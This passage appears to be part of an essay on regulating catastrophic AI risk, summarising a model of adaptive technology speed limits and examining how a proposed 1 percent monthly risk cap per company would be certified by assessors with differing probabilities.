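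Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a society that learns both as a company scales up a technology and as time passes, but scaling up is irreversible. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date that depends on what the regulator has learned so far. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes. Among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

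They recommend no particular pace, because the right cap depends on the regulator's beliefs. Their model also shows why learning may come too late. Some side effects appear only after a technology has run at large scale for a long time. Two years with a weak AI model and one day with a strong one may reveal less than two years with the strong one, but after those two years it is too late to undo the scaling. In an extension of the model, going slowly also gives people time to make the technology less harmful.

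Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a dangerous way to learn which world is the actual one. In the two-world example, thirty safe years multiply the odds in favour of the safer world by about 17, but getting that evidence means accepting a 54 percent chance of catastrophe over the same period. A laboratory test result that was 17 times as likely in the safer world would be equally strong evidence, and if the test itself was safe, it would provide that evidence before anyone was exposed to the hazard. It is an open question whether any such test exists for a loss of control.

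### What would a monthly cap certify?

The AI Futures Project's proposed risk cap of 1 percent a month per company would require someone to judge whether a company complies. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 15 percent chance that a company's system carries a 5 percent monthly risk of catastrophe, and an 85 percent chance that the monthly risk is 0.1 percent. The average is 0.84 percent, so the company passes. But if the risk is actually 5 percent, the company is running five times the permitted risk, with a 60 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months.

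A second assessor with the same evidence who assigns the first hypothesis a probability of 30 percent would arrive at 1.6 percent and refuse the certificate, though neither assessor has made a mistake. If the cap applies to the aggregate hazard, the assessor is certifying a personal probability, in Singpurwalla's sense.

Such a cap could also let the company add risk merely because no catastrophe has happened yet. After six safe months, the first assessor's average falls to 0.67 percent. The company could then make its system one and a half times as dangerous under both hypotheses and still comply, although the risk under the first hypothesis would now be 7.5 percent a month. The cap could also penalise a safety measure. In the earlier table, AI development without the measure would meet a limit of 0.012 a year in year 30, at 0.0102, but development with the measure would exceed it, at 0.0143.

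A cap on the within-world hazard would avoid these problems, but no company could pass under every hypothesis, because someone can always imagine a world in which a given system is deadly. The rule would therefore need a minimum probability below which the assessor may ignore a hypothesis, and that threshold would decide many cases. The company in this example fails with a threshold of 10 percent but passes easily with one of 20 percent.

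A certificate would be more informative if it gave the hypotheses separately. A regulator learns much more from "We are 85 percent confident that the monthly risk is 0.1 percent, and otherwise we think it is about 5 percent" than from "0.84 percent". With the longer statement, the regulator can see how bad the situation may be and ask which safeguards would help in the worse case and which evidence would make that case less likely.

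Nobody could check either version against outcomes in any reasonable time, because a month without a catastrophe has a probability of 95 percent under the first hypothesis and 99.9 percent under the second. Gan describes his results as a scenario built from risk judgments, not as estimated probabilities of catastrophe, and a certificate would have much the same status. Regulators could verify that the safeguards it relies on exist and work as described. They could also score the assessor's forecasts of lesser incidents. If an assessor gives many such incidents a 10 percent probability, about one in ten should happen, though a good score would be only indirect evidence of good judgment about catastrophe.
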